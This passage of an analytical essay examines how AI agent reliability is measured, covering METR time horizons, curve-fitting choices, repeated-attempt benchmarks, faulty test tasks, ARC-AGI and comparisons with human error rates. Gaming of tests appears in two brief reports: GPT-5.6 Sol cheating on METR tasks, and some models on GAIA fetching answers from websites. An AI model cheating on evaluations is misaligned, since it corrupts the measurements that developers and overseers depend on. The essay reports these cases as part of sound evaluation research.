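which gives b ≈ 0.81. At ten minutes, (10/137)^0.81 is about 0.12, and the success rate is 1/1.12, or about 89%. For the 99% horizon the bracket is 1/99, and the formula gives about half a minute.

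So a few months before Ngo's deadline, one of the best models available would have failed about one in nine attempts at ten-minute software tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 68 to 281 minutes, which, assuming the same slope, corresponds to success rates of 83% to 94% on ten-minute tasks. When METR re-estimated GPT-5 on its larger set of tasks in January 2026, the 50% horizon rose to 214 minutes.

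GPT-5's curve falls from 97% at two minutes to 78% at half an hour, but the true curve may be flatter over that range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Workers' ratings of AI output also give a flatter curve. On this evidence, the 89% is better read as a rough average for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, and Byrnes was right that within that range a task's length does little to predict whether AI can do it.

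### Tasks that always or never succeed

METR has broken down GPT-5's 50% success rate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If the tasks with mixed results all have a 50% success rate, two-thirds of the variance in outcomes comes from differences between tasks and one-third from luck on each attempt. Eight attempts in a row would all succeed on about 34% of tasks, compared with 0.4% if every task had a 50% success rate. The split isn't exact, because a task with a true success rate of 90% will succeed six times out of six about half the time. But luck alone can't explain it, because if every task had a 50% success rate, only one in 64 would have passed all six attempts.

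The fitted curve assigns the same success rate to every task of a given length, so it predicts 89% for all ten-minute tasks, including any that GPT-5 always fails.

Some tasks stay at 0% while average success rises. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, failed every attempt at "which_does_worse", one of the tasks METR has made public. Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, also failed every attempt, although its 50% horizon was more than twice as long. The failures may reflect a real gap in ability or a flaw in the task.

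### Why there is no 99% horizon

The formula can be evaluated at 99%, and the table does this for five models. Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* took the published horizons for the last four from METR's data file in October 2026. GPT-5's horizons are the original ones, from the older set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied success at 10 minutes | Implied 99% horizon |
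|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 89% | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 93% | 19 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 97% | 3.1 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 93% | 45 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 98% | 3.4 minutes |

The 99% horizons in the last column are not believable. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon five times as long as GPT-5's but a shorter 99% horizon. Gemini 3.1 Pro has about half the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 but ten times its 99% horizon. The data barely constrain the slopes of the curves, and small differences in slope produce enormous differences in the horizons when the formula extends the curves to 99%.

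METR publishes no 99% horizons for this reason. It estimates that measuring one would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, which is more than its whole task set contains. By the rule of three, even 300 straight successes would only put the failure rate below about 1%. The tasks have to be diverse because 300 reconciliations from ordinary months would never reveal the December problem.

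Tests that measure a 99% horizon would also need label noise (the share of tasks that are broken, unfair or wrongly marked) far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks are broken, a perfect model scores 98% however short the tasks are, and its measured 99% horizon is zero.

METR argues that this matters less than it might seem. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects the true horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend. Under the formula, if the slope b stays the same from model to model, every horizon is a fixed multiple of h, and they all double together. Some evidence supports a constant b. When METR predicted each model's results on families of tasks left out of the fit, a version with one slope shared by all models did better than the version with a separate slope for each.

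The argument is reasonable between 50% and 80% but weaker at 99%. Both published horizons come from one curve with two adjustable parameters, so their agreement is less informative than agreement between two separate measurements. The trend would also fail at high success rates if models had a small chance of a slip that stayed the same however short the task was. A model with at least a 2% chance of a slip on every task has no 99% horizon, even if its 50% horizon reaches a year. METR also tried a curve that capped success at 99.5%, an idea from research on how often people slip on trivial tasks.

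METR's trend, if correct, gives the growth rate of the 99% horizon but not its current length. A forecaster needs both to predict when models will complete 99% of ten-minute tasks.

### How failures on easy tasks distort the curve

In March 2026, METR investigated the cause of Claude Opus 4.6's 19-second figure. It replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

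The fit penalizes a failure more heavily the less likely the curve made it. A steep curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. If it gives a failure a 0.1% chance and the failure happens, the penalty is ln(1/0.001), or 6.9. The penalty is only 3.0 under a flatter curve that gave the same failure a 5% chance. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore push the fit towards a flatter curve, even if that makes it less accurate for tasks of a few hours.

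Flattening the curve lowers it for short tasks and raises it for long ones, which shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% horizon. Results on very long tasks would normally keep the curve low at the long end, but METR has no tasks over 30 hours. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper again. With the altered results, the formula would give Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of about 97% on ten-minute tasks instead of 93%, and a 99% horizon of about four minutes. The same change substantially lowered the 50% horizon only for Claude Opus 4.6, probably because that model was closest to the limit of what the tasks can measure.

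Failures on easy tasks complicate estimates of a 12-hour horizon, but they are the most relevant data in the set for a forecast about every ten-minute task. Claude Opus 4.6, released a month after Wildeford's market resolved, still failed some attempts at tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. METR describes such failures as occasional, so these tasks would be counterexamples by a 99% standard but not by Benx's.

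The choice of tasks affects the horizon estimate at least as much as the choice of curve. Without the 34 public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops by 40%, to about seven hours. Almost all of the drop comes from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR regards the high scores as legitimate.

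### Ord's constant-hazard model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that for every minute a task would take a person, the model runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake. Its chance of success then halves with each additional h minutes, as a radioactive sample does with each half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h)

This is a *constant-hazard* model. It has no slope to estimate, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it.

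For GPT-5, Ord's curve gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, a 99% horizon of two minutes and a 95% success rate on ten-minute tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, it gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, over 30 times the 19 seconds implied by METR's curve. The two curves have the same 50% horizon, so someone who knows only that figure can't tell whether Opus 4.6 fails one ten-minute task in a hundred or one in fourteen.

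METR's curve fits METR's data better than Ord's does. In Metavert's list, the 50% horizons are roughly four to ten times as long as the 80% horizons, whereas Ord's curve makes them about three times as long for every model. Part of this difference comes from the easy failures and from errors in task lengths, both of which lower the estimated 80% horizon. But even with its easy failures removed, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon more than four times as long as its 80% horizon.

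METR fitted a *Weibull* curve, a more general form of Ord's curve in which the risk per minute can rise, fall or stay constant, but didn't test Ord's curve itself. The Weibull curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as METR's usual curve. After a rough correction for errors in task lengths, it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 14 minutes. With the same 50% horizon, a constant risk would give an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 12 minutes. The data therefore favour a risk per minute that falls as tasks get longer.

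Ord could still be right about individual tasks. Suppose the risk is constant within each task but varies between tasks, so that half have a half-life of 20 minutes and half have a half-life of 20 hours (again, invented numbers). The 50% horizon for the whole collection is then 87 minutes, and the 80% horizon is 14 minutes, about a sixth as long. Most successes on long tasks come from the easy half, so the average risk per minute appears to fall. GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks and never at others, which is what you would expect if tasks of the same length differ a lot.

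### Are the published 80% horizons wrong?

The 80% horizon is closer to what an employer needs than the 50% horizon, but critics have argued that estimates of it are very inaccurate. On METR's own tasks, the estimates are probably too short. The alternative curves METR tried raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, and METR concedes that the figure was something of an afterthought. Because the original curve has only two adjustable parameters, a model's estimated 80% horizon can even fall when the model improves on very hard tasks.

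In real work, though, the horizon may be much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes tasks for their own staff. He calculated that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend to newer models gives 80% horizons 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

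Those multiples overstate METR's error because they compare real work with an extrapolation, not with METR's measurements. The task lengths aren't directly comparable either, because an expert who knows the field can finish some of METR's tasks much faster than its testers, perhaps ten times faster by the estimate Naam cites. But these differences don't remove the most awkward discrepancy, which is at two companies that build AI and have staff who know how to use it. About one attempt in five fails there on tasks of around ten minutes, while METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring, implies about one in 44.

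Marking explains some of the gap. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program marks each attempt. In follow-up work, METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead. The choice of tasks also biases the scores, in both directions. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, which lowers the scores. But AI companies train their models heavily on work that a program can mark, which probably raises them.

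Others object that even an 80% success threshold is too low. One argument on the page of Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that unsupervised commercial use requires 95% to 99.9%, depending on the field. METR agrees that some tasks aren't worth automating below 98%.

### The newest measurements

As of October 2026, the longest 50% horizon on METR's list was 17.4 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

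In June, METR had a different problem measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on tasks. Metavert reports that the model's 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

METR published a broader set of tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities that matter for AI research and reports that these are getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Progress on work that a program can check remains exponential, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. In one test,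 models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These additions help measure the strongest models on the longest tasks. They do little for ten-minute tasks, where we still lack several hundred varied and flawlessly marked examples.

### Outside software

All these horizons describe software work. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found that horizons grew at similar rates but from very different starting points. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use, where a model works by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR attributes this partly to poor perception.

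Ngo's forecast was about "any computer task", so this difference matters. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the end of 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes on software tasks. If the ratio held for that model, its 50% horizon for visual computer use was between three and seven minutes. At Ngo's deadline, a leading model would then have failed most ten-minute tasks that required reading a screen, while succeeding on more than 90% of ten-minute software tasks.

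In some task collections, length isn't a good guide to difficulty. SWE-Lancer is a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, which should roughly reflect the hours each job takes. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate.

*OSWorld* (2024), by Tianbao Xie and colleagues, is the best-known test of visual computer use, and forecasters also tried to predict its 2025 scores. It has 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as spreadsheets, email and web browsers, and a script checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. The median task takes a person about two minutes. People complete about 72% of the tasks, and the best model completed 12% when the test came out. By March 2026 models had overtaken people. OpenAI reported a score of 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test.

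Two-minute tasks are well within Ngo's limit, and a model that fails a quarter of them is far from completing every one. The human score of 72% doesn't show that the model met the forecast, which said that AI would beat "any human". That score is an average over computer science students who hadn't used the particular programs before, and another person may well be able to do a task that one student failed.

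Some of the remaining failures come from faulty tasks. Epoch AI examined OSWorld in 2025 and found serious errors in about a tenth of its tasks. Even a flawless model might therefore score only around 90%, and a list of its failures would be full of broken tasks. Anyone looking for a real counterexample in OSWorld would have to check the failures one at a time.

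## Tests designed to find failures: repeated attempts, reworded requests and problems easy for people

METR chose its tasks to cover a range of lengths, so it found persistent failures more or less by accident. Other testers look for failures deliberately by giving a model the same task several times, rewording the request, or collecting problems that people find easy and models find hard. These tests find counterexamples to a universal forecast efficiently, but they misrepresent how often a model fails in ordinary use.

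### The same task several times

τ-bench, the customer-service test for which Yao and colleagues devised pass^k, has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. A second language model plays the customer. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop's rules allow only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money. The model under test has to follow the rules, look up her order and change the shop's database. A program then checks that the database is in the one correct final state and that the replies included the right amounts. The simulated customer words things differently each time, so a repeated attempt is like serving another customer with the same problem.

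In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks and 35% at the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks, the chance that it succeeds in all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. That is poor for a shop, but it would have been about 2% if every task had a 61% success rate, so GPT-4o must have nearly always got some of the tasks right.

Newer models do much better. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, reran the English tasks and found that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 81% of attempts on the shop tasks and 87% on the airline tasks. The open model GLM-5.2 reached 98% on a later set about troubleshooting mobile phones. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has also added harder banking tasks. When its *τ-knowledge* described them, the best model averaged about 37%.

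Two tests from 2026 measured how models perform over repeated attempts. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 models on 555 tasks with simulated customer records, and each model tried each task three times. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks, with five attempts per task. In these tasks, a request to an online service has failed, for example because a login expired, and the model must fix the problem and finish the job. The last column of the table shows what pass^k would be if every task had the same success rate.

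| Source | Model | Average success | All attempts succeed | If all tasks were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, shop tasks | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (8 attempts) | 2% |
| Wan and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini | 68.5% | 42% (5 attempts) | 15% |
| Wan and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 80.6% | 66% (5 attempts) | 34% |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78% (3 attempts) | 63% |

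In every row the model's score is much higher than the figure in the last column, so its failures are concentrated on certain tasks. Failures were even more concentrated for the leading models in Wan and colleagues' test. Their pass^5 was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rate, because they completed most tasks every time and failed most of the others every time. No model completed more than 92.3% of the tasks even once in five attempts, so each model failed at least 7.7% of them every time. Tasks failed every time account for more than half of the leading models' failures.

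This changes how strong a single failure is as evidence. When GPT-5.4 mini fails a task, it may well succeed on the next try. When a leading model fails one, the task is more likely to be one it can't do, and so a candidate counterexample. There are still enough exceptions to matter. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 480 of Banerjee and colleagues' tasks in the second round. In the third, it failed 15 of those and completed 15 others, for the same total.

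Failures are also concentrated in certain kinds of work. Customer support was the hardest of Banerjee and colleagues' nine business areas, with an average success rate of 56% across models, against 77% for the next hardest. All 16 models did worse there than overall. Muse Glimmer 30B, a fairly small open model that ranked twelfth overall, did best at customer support. A company would therefore pick Gemini if it chose by average success, but Muse if it chose by performance in the worst area.

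*ClawTrack* (2026) suggests that the worst areas for today's models include tasks with images and other media. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first on 229 tasks without media, succeeding at least once in three attempts on 76% of them. On 91 tasks with media, it fell to eighth place with 26%. GPT-5.5 led on the media tasks but succeeded in all three attempts on only 18% of them.

### The worst runs

Repeating attempts also lets a tester measure how bad the worst runs are. In the trade-data test from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 were nearly tied on average, at 0.930 and 0.924. Over the worst fifth of their 50 runs, Haiku averaged 0.799 and GPT-5 averaged 0.720, with a lowest score of zero.

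GPT-5 is more dependable by another measure, however. It scored at least 0.9 in 72% of runs, compared with 60% for Haiku. GPT-5 is the better choice if any work scoring below 0.9 has to be redone, while Haiku is better if a very bad submission could go unnoticed and do damage.

Zhang and colleagues also found a specific cause for failures that would look random to a tester who knew only the success rate, which was about half. In the version of the task with duplicated records, GPT-4o tended to request page zero, which was off by one. It tried a different page number at some point in all 14 runs that succeeded and in none of the 16 that failed. A developer who knew this could remove the failures with one line of instructions.

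GPT-5.5 completed about 95% of the single steps in Wan and colleagues' test and 73% of the 20-step jobs. If failures were independent, it would have completed only about 35% of those jobs. Part of the difference comes from the marking, which checks only the end result and the earlier steps it depends on. The rest probably arises because a model that completes the early steps in a particular simulated company tends to complete the later ones too.

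The failures on these long jobs were also clustered. On jobs that at least one model completed, 77% of failed 20-step runs did all the required work but then submitted a wrong or incomplete final answer. Almost all of those runs came from two of the nine simulated companies. Forecasters who multiply the success rates of individual steps will therefore be too pessimistic about jobs like these, at least on average.

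### Has reliability improved?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measures reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over the 24 months up to mid-2026. The tasks were 165 research questions from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench.

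They ran each task five times, then again with five rewordings, with simulated technical faults and with changes to the format of the data. They also asked the models how confident they were. From all this they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

- consistency, which covers whether the model gets the same result, takes the same steps and uses similar resources each time
- robustness to rewording, faults and changes of format
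- predictability, meaning how well the model's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, meaning how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

Their overall score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, since an average could hide a rare disaster.

They concluded that reliability had improved only slightly while average success rose quickly. Reliability scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* currently range from 0.69 to 0.87, while average success ranges from 17% to 80%.

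How small this improvement looks depends on the scale. The lowest-ranked model falls 0.31 short of a perfect reliability score and the highest-ranked falls 0.13 short, a reduction of more than half. Their failure rates are 83% and 25%, a reduction of more than two-thirds. Measured this way, reliability has still lagged, but by much less. Many models also score close to 1 for handling technical faults, which leaves little room for the overall score to rise.

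A high consistency score can also be misleading, because consistent failure counts as consistency. For each task, the measure of consistent outcomes is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five attempts that succeed. It is 1 for five successes or five failures, and 0.36 for four successes and one failure. The model that succeeds only 17% of the time scores 0.80, not far below the 0.85 of the most accurate model. (An early version of the formula gave zero to any task with mixed results. The range of 30% to 75% in the original announcement came from that version, and the corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87.)

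The consistency measure can still be used to calculate how much of the variation comes from luck on each attempt, because p(1 − p) equals (1 − (2p − 1)²)/4. For the top-ranked model, which succeeds 75% of the time with a consistency of 0.83, luck accounts for about 28% of the variance after a correction for having only five attempts. This is close to the one-third for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. The rest of the variance comes from differences between tasks.

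Users can't yet rely on a model's confidence to predict which tasks it will fail. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failed attempts, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Recent models are better than earlier ones at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they haven't improved at identifying their failures.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but they answer the objection that reliability therefore needs no separate attention by pointing out that current models are far from perfect. *New Paper* puts the success rate needed for unsupervised high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%. Rabanser and colleagues concede that models would reach perfect reliability in about three years if the trend were a straight line, but they doubt that it is, because they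 expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before.

### The same request in other words

A person who understands "cancel my subscription" also understands "end my plan". Models often treat such requests differently, so test designers have to decide whose wording to use.

In 2024, *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, by Bowen Cao and colleagues, reported models' best, average and worst results across ten wordings of each request. Its test, RobustAlpacaEval, compared models' answers with those of a reference model. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with the worst wording of each request and about 55% with the best. That model is now very old, but reporting all three results is still a good idea because they matter in different situations. The best result matters if an expert can spend two months on the prompt, the average matters for a mixed crowd of users,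 and the worst matters if every customer must get a correct answer.

Rabanser and colleagues have newer figures but report only an average. They divide a model's success rate on reworded tasks by its rate on the originals, and the ratios on the Princeton list range from 0.76 to 0.96. The model with the highest overall reliability scores 0.84, so it loses roughly one success in six when tasks are reworded. Most leading models lost little on the airline tasks, but several lost much more on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a slight misreading does limited damage in an airline's system, which allows only a few possible actions, but can send the model on a completely different search on the open web.

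Performance on the worst wording will be lower than these averages, and it falls as testers try more wordings. If a model succeeds with each of ten wordings 95% of the time and the failures are independent, it succeeds with all ten only about 60% of the time.

Translation is an extreme kind of rewording. *J-tau* is a Japanese version of τ-bench, with Japanese names, addresses and prices. On 80 shop tasks that needed no other repair, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 82.5% of the time in English and 85.4% in Japanese. Kimi K3, a leading open model at the time, fell from 84% in English to 48% in Japanese. One cause is a line in the original instructions that asks for output in JSON, a data format. In Japanese, Kimi was more likely to apply this to its replies, and sent customers strings of code instead of sentences. Yano and colleagues plan to remove the line.

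A real company could easily write the same instruction, even though it may seem like a flaw in the test rather than in Kimi. Whether the instruction produces a counterexample depends on whether a model has to cope with whatever instructions a person would get, which Wildeford's thread left open.

### Telling failures from faulty tests

Testers find more faulty tests when they look more closely for failures. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Yano and colleagues later checked a revised version and judged about 10% of the airline and shop tasks invalid. In some of the invalid tasks, the customer has several payment cards and no stated preference, so the model can only guess which card matches the answer key.

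Faulty tasks have an outsized effect on strong models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 95% of attempts at 41 sound airline tasks and 28% of attempts at six faulty ones. The faulty tasks made up an eighth of the total but accounted for about two-thirds of its failures. After Yano and colleagues repaired the six tasks in Japanese, the model's success rate on them rose to 78%.

Scoring errors can also inflate a model's score. τ-bench treated empty replies as technical faults and, if they persisted, excluded the attempt from the score. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, ended half of its airline attempts with an empty reply and still scored 93%. When Yano and colleagues counted those attempts as failures, it scored 29%.

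Lenient marking has a similar effect. Banerjee and colleagues found that judging only what the model told the customer would raise success rates by about 11 percentage points. In one case the model charged a customer twice for a $15.50 purchase. Its reply was fine, and it passed the checks on which actions it took and in what order. The error showed only in the customer's loyalty points, which came to 310 instead of 155.

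Princeton found that models taking the GAIA test could reach the answers, which were in a file on the test computer and on several websites, and that some models had gone straight to those websites. The team has since blocked access to the file and the websites.

Joshua Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected faulty questions by hand in fifteen popular tests for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). They call the results *platinum benchmarks*. The leading models of early 2025 still failed some of the cleaned questions, including school-level arithmetic problems, so faults in the original tests didn't explain all of their errors.

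Some cases remain hard to classify even after inspection. All 19 models failed 18 of Wan and colleagues' 467 tasks in all five attempts. These tasks look unfair because their instructions leave out intermediate steps that the marking program checks. But a reference solution passes, so they aren't impossible, and Wan and colleagues leave the cause of the failures open. The 18 tasks make up half of the 7.7% that even the model with the most solved tasks failed. Whether a forecast about every task proves correct could depend on how such cases are classified.

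### Problems that people find easy

A model's failure is a clean counterexample only if people can do the task easily, and some testers write such tasks on purpose. SimpleBench consists of trick questions about everyday situations. When it came out in 2024, nine people averaged 84% and the best model scored 42%.

The best-known series is ARC-AGI, by the AI researcher François Chollet. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In the third version, the solver explores unfamiliar games without instructions.

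Chollet has also proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This is a universal claim like Ngo's, with "easy for ordinary people" in place of "ten minutes". A single new puzzle can therefore show that AGI hasn't arrived, even if AI does perfectly on every existing one.

A task described as easy for people may still be hard for an average person. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private tasks of the first version and scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every task. For the second version, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and the organisers kept tasks that at least two had solved, so a task that eight out of ten people failed could qualify. This is a reasonable way to show that a task is possible, but it compares the model with the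 best of several people on each task. That standard is close to Ngo's "any human" and higher than matching an average person.

Models have caught up quickly. When the third version came out in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, and the best was Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, with 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, according to Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. ARC Prize lists GPT-6 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.0% on the second.

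The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the software around the model. OpenAI's version keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the standard version doesn't. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a rule Chollet had already given for such cases, which bans software made specially for the test but allows general settings that any paying customer can use. By that rule, a tester can make a task look like a counterexample by running the model with poor settings.

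A solver can score 99.9% without beating humans on every level. The test scores a solver partly by how many actions it needs, because it is meant to measure how much experience a solver takes to learn a game. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On about one level in 25, it did no better than that baseline, so it didn't beat the best human player either. This is a minor weakness, but a forecast that AI will "beat any human on any computer task" is false if such a level counts as a task.

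The results also vary widely between models of the same age. In September 2026, Grok 4.7 scored 10% on the third version and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 3%. Most universal forecasts depend only on the best model, but a company that uses one of the others is relying on a model that still fails at games ordinary people can work out.

### Why models fail at easy things

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues offered an influential explanation in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They argued that because language models first learn by predicting text, they should do worse on tasks that are rare in text and on tasks whose correct answer is an unlikely string of words, even when the task is no harder. For example, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was unlikely. In 2024, the same group found the same tendency in o1, an early model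 trained to reason at length, although o1 did much better overall.

A tester can use the explanation to decide where to look for failures. Months in which a customer pays in two instalments are rarer than months in which nobody does, and the unusual totals they produce may be less likely than tidy ones.

GPT-6 Astra learned nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which are unfamiliar by design, so the claim that models can't cope with what they haven't seen no longer fits the best models. Rare tasks may well still be somewhat harder for them than common ones. The ARC scores can't test this, because they don't compare common and rare versions of the same task. If rare tasks are harder, the last failures would be concentrated among them as average success approaches 100%.

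### What a selected failure is evidence for

Critics of these tests correctly object that finding a failure by searching for it doesn't show how often models fail. In early 2026, models that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 could still do most hour-long software tasks. The games in that test are not part of ordinary office work.

A single failure is enough to make a universal forecast false, but only if it meets the forecast's conditions. The task has to fit the time limit, people have to be able to do it, and the marking has to be sound. The model has to fall short of the agreed standard with reasonable settings, on the date the forecast covers. An ARC-AGI-3 game that takes a person ten minutes would have been a good counterexample to Ngo's forecast at the end of 2025, but by September 2026 it would probably have been useless against a similar forecast.

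In 2023 Jessica Taylor considered a puzzle that asks for a list of words with certain repetitions. She predicted that models might solve that exact puzzle by 2025, but that a similar problem that is easy for people would probably remain unsolved. She later marked her prediction as false.

Taylor's guess was sensible in 2023, when changing a few details of a puzzle often made a model fail. It turned out wrong because models improved at the whole family of similar puzzles, not just the famous one. Her mistake is a reason to avoid predicting that a *particular* weakness will last. It is much weaker evidence that no weaknesses will be left, because she considered only puzzles close to one example, while a search for weaknesses can cover all computer tasks.

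### How reliable are people?

People also fail at trivial tasks, perhaps once in every 100 to 200 tries, for example by pressing the wrong key or skipping a line. At that rate, a person who does 100 such tasks has a 37% to 61% chance of getting them all right.

A fixed standard can therefore be too strict for any person to meet. If "can do the task" means succeeding 99.9% of the time, people can't do trivial tasks. A model that fails once in 500 attempts also falls short, even though it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Rabanser and colleagues want 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes work, which allows at most a fifth of the errors people make on trivial tasks. People run airlines and power stations with the help of checklists, alarms and colleagues who check their work. It would be fairer to compare an unaided model with an unaided person, or a model inside such a system with a person inside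 it.

Ngo's forecast already compares AI with people and doesn't require it to be perfect, so a single slip on an easy task isn't a counterexample. The model would have to fail at that task more often than a person does.

Even when a model and a person fail equally often, the model's errors can be harder to correct. The two ARC testers failed different tasks, so each could have corrected the other. If two people each fail one task in 100, and their errors are independent, both fail the same task only once in 10,000. A second attempt by a leading model helps far less when the model fails the same tasks every time. A different model may not help either, since all 19 of Wan and colleagues' models failed the same 18 tasks. A firm that replaces two clerks with two copies of one model could end up with more uncorrected errors, even if the model makes fewer errors than either clerk.

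Comparing models with people also requires many attempts. By the rule of three, it takes about 600 straight successes at a task to show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 200 attempts. The tests in this section mostly used between three and ten attempts per task. That is enough to find a task that a model always fails, but not to show that the model does an easy task as dependably as a person.

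## Ratings by experienced workers: how often the output is good enough to use

Experienced workers can judge output that no program can mark, such as a reply to an angry customer, so researchers have asked them to rate what AI produces. The ratings cover a much wider range of office work than automatically marked tests do. They are nearly all averages, though, so readers can learn little from them about which tasks a model can never do.

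### The MIT study

The largest set of ratings comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech collected 60,845 ratings of answers by 41 language models. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out the kinds of task on which a language model would cut a worker's time by at least 10%, which made up 63% of the list. They then used GPT-5 to write specific tasks of each kind, with all the necessary information in about 150 words. The results cover 12,078 tasks of 6,648 kinds.

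In one five-minute task, a waiter whose till has stopped working has to write three bills for a table of five, with different taxes on food and alcohol. A plate of calamari, normally $12 but half price during happy hour, is split between two of the bills. One model charged each of those bills $6 for the calamari instead of $3. Another model got all three bills right.

The raters lived in the United States and had worked in the occupation for at least six months. Each rater confirmed that a task was realistic, said how long it would take, and scored answers from five models. The researchers didn't mention that AI had written the answers. They discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because its quality was poor.

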